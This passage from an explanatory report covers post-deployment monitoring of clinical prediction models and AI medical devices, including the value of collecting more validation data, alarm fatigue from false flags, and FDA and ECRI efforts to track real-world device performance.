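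In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) extend the calculation to samples of a given size. Starting again from 500 patients, they estimate that perfect information would gain the equivalent of 1,004 correctly treated patients a year nationally. A further sample of 1,000 patients would gain 806 of these, and increasing that sample beyond 4,000 would add little. At risk thresholds of 5% and 10%, more data had no value because they were not expected to change the decision.

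The two papers' estimates of the value of perfect information differ by a factor of 2.5, although both use the same threshold and, in both, 43 of the 500 patients (8.6%) died. The later calculation adds a weak prior assumption. This probably matters because only two of the patients who died had a predicted risk below 2%, so even a weak assumption changes the estimated number of missed deaths. The value of further data is hard to estimate when there are few cases.

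The value of collecting more data also depends on how many decisions the data will inform. A hospital that treats 1,200 heart attacks a year would gain the equivalent of about one patient a year from perfect information, which may not justify a large local study. A national body could justify such a study because the results would inform decisions at many hospitals.

### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many unimportant alarms may stop responding to them (alarm fatigue). Suppose a hospital checks 20 models every month, with 100 new patients per check and a 5% false-alarm rate. If accuracy has dropped in 1% of the checks, the hospital can expect about 13 flags a year, of which 12 are false. If staff then investigate only half of the flags, the chance that a real 5-point drop is investigated falls from 41% to about 20%.

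Singh and colleagues give alarm fatigue as a reason to set a tolerance and a minimum subgroup size before testing, although their experiments do not measure how staff respond. Matching the response to the evidence also helps limit alarm fatigue. A first flag might start an automatic check of the pipeline, and a person would step in only if that check finds nothing and new outcomes also look bad. Sadeghian and colleagues give their procedure a penalty for every alert, by default a twentieth of the cost of retraining, because otherwise it could send unlimited alerts.

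### What regulators ask of monitoring

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues, proposes testing first for a change in the data and then for a performance drop larger than a tolerance. The next step is to look for the affected subgroup, which would guide label collection and recalibration. The paper notes that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines emphasize statistically valid monitoring in real use, but it cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

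That order is risky when data are limited. If the hospital tests performance only after detecting a change in the data, it will skip the more important test whenever it misses a change. A hospital that already has outcomes should test performance directly.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*. Respondents disagreed about how much new regulation is needed. Device makers and their associations wanted the agency to rely on its existing quality-system rules, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association warned that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff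 to manage complex AI systems, as 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices* reports. The smaller of these hospitals are also likely to have the fewest cases to test.

The FDA also lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that a manufacturer can document minor changes internally if they fall within the plan, while other changes need a focused review or a new submission. A rule for adjusting an intercept, with its threshold and minimum sample size, would be easier to specify in advance than open-ended retraining. A hospital that gets a flag on a purchased device may therefore have to report it to the manufacturer and restrict use in the meantime.

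In 2026 the FDA gave ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Someone has to be able to override the tool, suspend it across a unit and declare it safe to use again. ECRI has separately opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors, as Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

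The FDA and ECRI are setting up a system to monitor AI medical devices in hospitals, according to the Taiwanese news report *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and build a public website that shows their performance. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, so many may still have few cases at any one hospital, but pooled records could show how often a device's accuracy drops at a new site and by how much. A hospital needs both figures to decide whether a flag from 100 patients is worth acting on.
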